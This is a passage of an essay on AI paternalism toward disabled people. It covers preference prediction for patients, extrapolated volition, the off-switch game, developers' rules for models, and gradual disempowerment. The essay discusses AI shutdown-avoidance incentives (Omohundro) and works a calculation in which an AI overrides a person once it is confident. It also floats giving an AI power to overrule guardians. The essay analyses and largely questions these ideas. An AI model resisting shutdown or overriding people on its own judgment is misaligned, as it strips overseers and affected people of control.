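Models can also err in the other direction. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts as disabled people. The posts were much more cheerful than real ones from Reddit and left out many of the difficulties. Real posts may be unusually gloomy, since people often go online when they need help. But the paper also cites a study in which models filling in questionnaires as disabled people reported lower life satisfaction. The same kind of model may therefore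 produce an inspiring story or a sad one, depending on the task.

For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, published in May 2026, researchers gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would choose. The paper reports that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A model can do this just by choosing what the majority prefers. If 70 percent of people prefer the first life, a model that picks it will match 70 percent of them, while two people chosen at random will agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). And if most Americans wrongly imagine that life on a ventilator is unbearable, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

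### Predicting what a patient would want

Some doctors and philosophers hope to use AI to predict which treatment patients would choose when they cannot say what they want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the idea to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed in 2014 surveying many people about hypothetical illnesses, then basing the prediction on a patient's age, religion and other characteristics.

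Relatives usually make these predictions now, but not very well. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no better than chance, which seems too harsh, and notes that about 30 percent of patients change their own minds unpredictably. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Gonzalez, Engelhard and colleagues, cites earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 predicted average choices with about 70 percent accuracy, but adds that it was unclear whether the models could capture differences between patients.

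A newer proposal is to train a model on the patient's messages and other writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those messages show what the patient wanted, people can simply read them, and if they don't, the model will invent something plausible. This objection is slightly too simple, because a model might find a pattern across ten thousand messages, which no relative has time to read. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that guessing a dying person's wishes is often very stressful for relatives.

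A woman who has never spoken or written leaves no messages for an AI to learn from. Michael Hickson, according to his family, could answer yes or no by moving his head, so an AI that helped the hospital staff ask him questions would have been more useful to him than one that guessed his answers.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". His simplest example is a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. If he knew, he would want box B. Similarly, a newly paralysed man who asks to die might want to live if he knew how most people in his position feel. Larry McAfee changed his mind once he had help.

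Experts have long made similar claims about the people in their charge. Holmes wrote that the people concerned often did not feel that sterilization was a sacrifice, and Miller and Gwynne treated residents' complaints as distress about their own condition. Yudkowsky's AI would have to work out people's informed wishes instead of assuming those wishes matched its own. But a patient who is told that a wiser version of himself agrees with the doctor cannot check whether this is true.

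There may also be more than one wiser version of a person. The cyclist before her accident and the same woman five years later could both be well informed and still disagree. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. The AI he proposed would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need much more agreement to push people into something than to stop them from doing something they would regret. That caution would probably protect deaf parents from an order to give their child an implant. But stopping people because they would regret their choice is still paternalism, and doing nothing can also be a decision, as when parents postpone a deaf baby's implant.

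The problem is even harder if the AI can change what people want, because it could then produce the approval that seems to justify its actions. Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, ran an experiment with 160 people, some of whom chatted with a simulated disabled character while an AI coach suggested replies. People often rejected the coach's biased suggestions, but those who received them got better at telling prejudiced scenes from neutral ones and also judged the scenes more negatively overall. Advice can apparently affect people's judgment even when they reject it.

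Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to define an AI's goal when it can influence people's preferences. Each either gave the AI reasons to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. Later approval is therefore weak evidence unless someone can compare it with the views of people the AI has not influenced. The home care trial had a comparison group, but there would be none if everyone relied on the same AI.

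### An adviser with no profession to protect

Home care agencies stood to lose business if disabled people hired their own helpers, so they had a motive to doubt that this was safe. An AI has no professional association and no colleagues to embarrass, and a benevolent one could tell people when they would be better off without it.

But a company or government would run the AI, and companies usually earn more when people use their products more. Even an AI with no interest in money would have a reason to hold on to its position. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Helping people is such a goal, so good intentions don't remove this motive and may strengthen it. When the managers at Le Court threatened to expel troublesome residents, they may have reasoned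 similarly that they couldn't run a good home without being in charge of it.

### When a machine should let people overrule it

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) described a possible remedy in *The Off-Switch Game*. If a person knows what they want and a robot is unsure, the robot does best by letting the person stop it, so it has a reason to accept control without anyone forcing it to.

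The argument becomes weaker if the person can be wrong. Suppose an operation is worth 10 points to a woman if it suits her and −10 if it doesn't. An AI thinks the operation would suit her with probability *p*, where *p* is more than half, and that she will judge correctly with probability *q*. If the AI decides for her, it will choose the operation, and she can expect 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1) points. If it lets her decide, she rightly accepts with probability *pq* and wrongly accepts with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so she can expect 10(*p* + *q* − 1) points. Letting her decide is better only when *q* is greater than *p*.

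| AI's confidence that the operation suits her | Points if the AI decides | Points if she decides and is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 |

An AI that followed this rule would defer to her only while it trusted her judgment more than its own. Once it became confident, the rule would no longer protect her, whether or not that confidence was justified. Albert Priddy could have accepted the same rule at the Virginia colony, since he was confident in his own judgment and thought very little of Carrie Buck's.

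The calculation also gives no value to her making the decision herself. The residents of Le Court cared about making their own decisions, even about bedtimes. Adding 3 points for that would make letting her decide the better option in every row of the table. But if the AI chooses how many points to add, it still controls the outcome.

### The same mistake everywhere

A single AI advising everybody might make the same mistake everywhere, but human experts have also shared mistakes widely without AI. In Iezzoni and colleagues' survey, 82.4 percent of doctors agreed that disability made life worse, and oralist schools once taught a similar share of American deaf pupils.

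However, if 80 percent of doctors share a mistake, a patient who sees three at random has a 49 percent chance of seeing at least one who doesn't (1 − 0.8³). If an AI shares the mistake, she will probably hear it all three times she asks. Asking different companies' models may help less than she hopes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models can also lose the variety among people, as the title of *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) indicates.

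A shared AI would have one advantage over a profession, which is that its developer could correct it everywhere at once. Deaf children waited decades for schools to accept what Stokoe had shown about sign language. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and Stokoe could notice it because he did not get his opinion of signing from the same source as everyone else.

### What developers tell their models

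In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. For now, it should also put human oversight above its own ethical judgment, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values that it does not detect. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

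The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec leave less room for benevolence. Models should consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when they interpret their rules, but should not set out to benefit humanity unless instructed to. They also should not pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

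Anthropic's rules let a model form a view of what is good for someone but restrict how it may act on that view. OpenAI's rules prohibit a model from setting out to improve the world uninvited. A model that sterilized patients on its own initiative would break all three sets of rules.

The rules give less guidance on which humans should be in control. Suppose a company that runs group homes uses a model to decide when residents go to bed. Because the company is the customer, the model may be fully under human control even though the residents have no control over it. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how far a customer can turn a model against its users, but a resident who never types anything may not count as a user.

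A model may also behave differently from its written rules. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes labels for medical AI systems that would disclose their default values, including how much weight they give to quality of life. With such a label, a patient could at least see which values she disagreed with.

### Courts, votes, strikes and exit

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and brings in the money, governments and companies need people less. Each loss of influence then makes the next harder to resist, since a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrain those companies.

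Strikes would probably stop working first. The students at Gallaudet won by shutting down a university that could not run without people on campus, but a service run by AI could carry on while everyone picketed. People can also leave a service, but only if they have somewhere else to go. John Evans could leave Le Court once the authorities agreed to pay for help outside it, and people who disliked the home care allowance could go back to an agency. If human doctors and helpers have lost their skills, people who are unhappy with one AI can only move to another.

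Disabled people already face a small version of this problem. The American Foundation for the Blind found in a survey that automated job interviews and tests can shut out disabled applicants when no human is there to help. One applicant had to ask ChatGPT what the pictures in a test showed, and its answer kept changing.

Courts and elections could continue to exist, but they would have no effect unless someone carried out their decisions. The Japanese government paid the people it had sterilized because it obeyed its judges. Judges reviewing an AI's decision would also need evidence from someone other than that AI, or the hearing could be a formality, as Carrie Buck's was.

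The history of disability gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues. Disabled people never had much labour to withhold, yet they won laws and money. But they often had more powerful allies, such as the trade unions that supported the San Francisco occupation. If AI made almost everyone's work unnecessary, there might be no such allies left.

AI could also make it easier to contest decisions. It could give someone like Carrie Buck a capable lawyer for almost nothing, and tell someone like her sister Doris what the surgeon had really done. Both would benefit greatly, as long as the AI worked for them and not for the colony.

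### Human control and human paternalism

Keeping humans in control would also leave many disabled people subject to those who decide for them now. Judges in many American states can still authorize forced sterilization, and staff at the Judge Rotenberg Center still give shocks. The people who decided for Jenny Hatch kept her in group homes against her wishes. A powerful AI that respected her wishes would have let her go home on the first day, which is a reason against withholding such power from AI.

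This reply isn't decisive, because an AI that never makes mistakes isn't the only alternative to today's guardians. An AI that freed Hatch because it judged her capable of choosing could confine another woman because it judged her incapable, and that woman might have nobody to appeal to, whereas Hatch had a judge who could overrule her guardians.

People can also use AI without giving it the last word. A disabled woman could employ an AI on the same terms as a helper under consumer direction. It could explain the guardianship papers, find her a lawyer and keep a record of what she has asked for. That would reduce other people's power over her without making the AI her guardian.

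It would not work for someone who cannot direct a helper at all. An AI that watched such a person all day might learn to recognise her pain much better than a guardian who visits twice a year. A court could hear what the AI had observed and let an independent advocate question it, while still leaving the decision to a judge.
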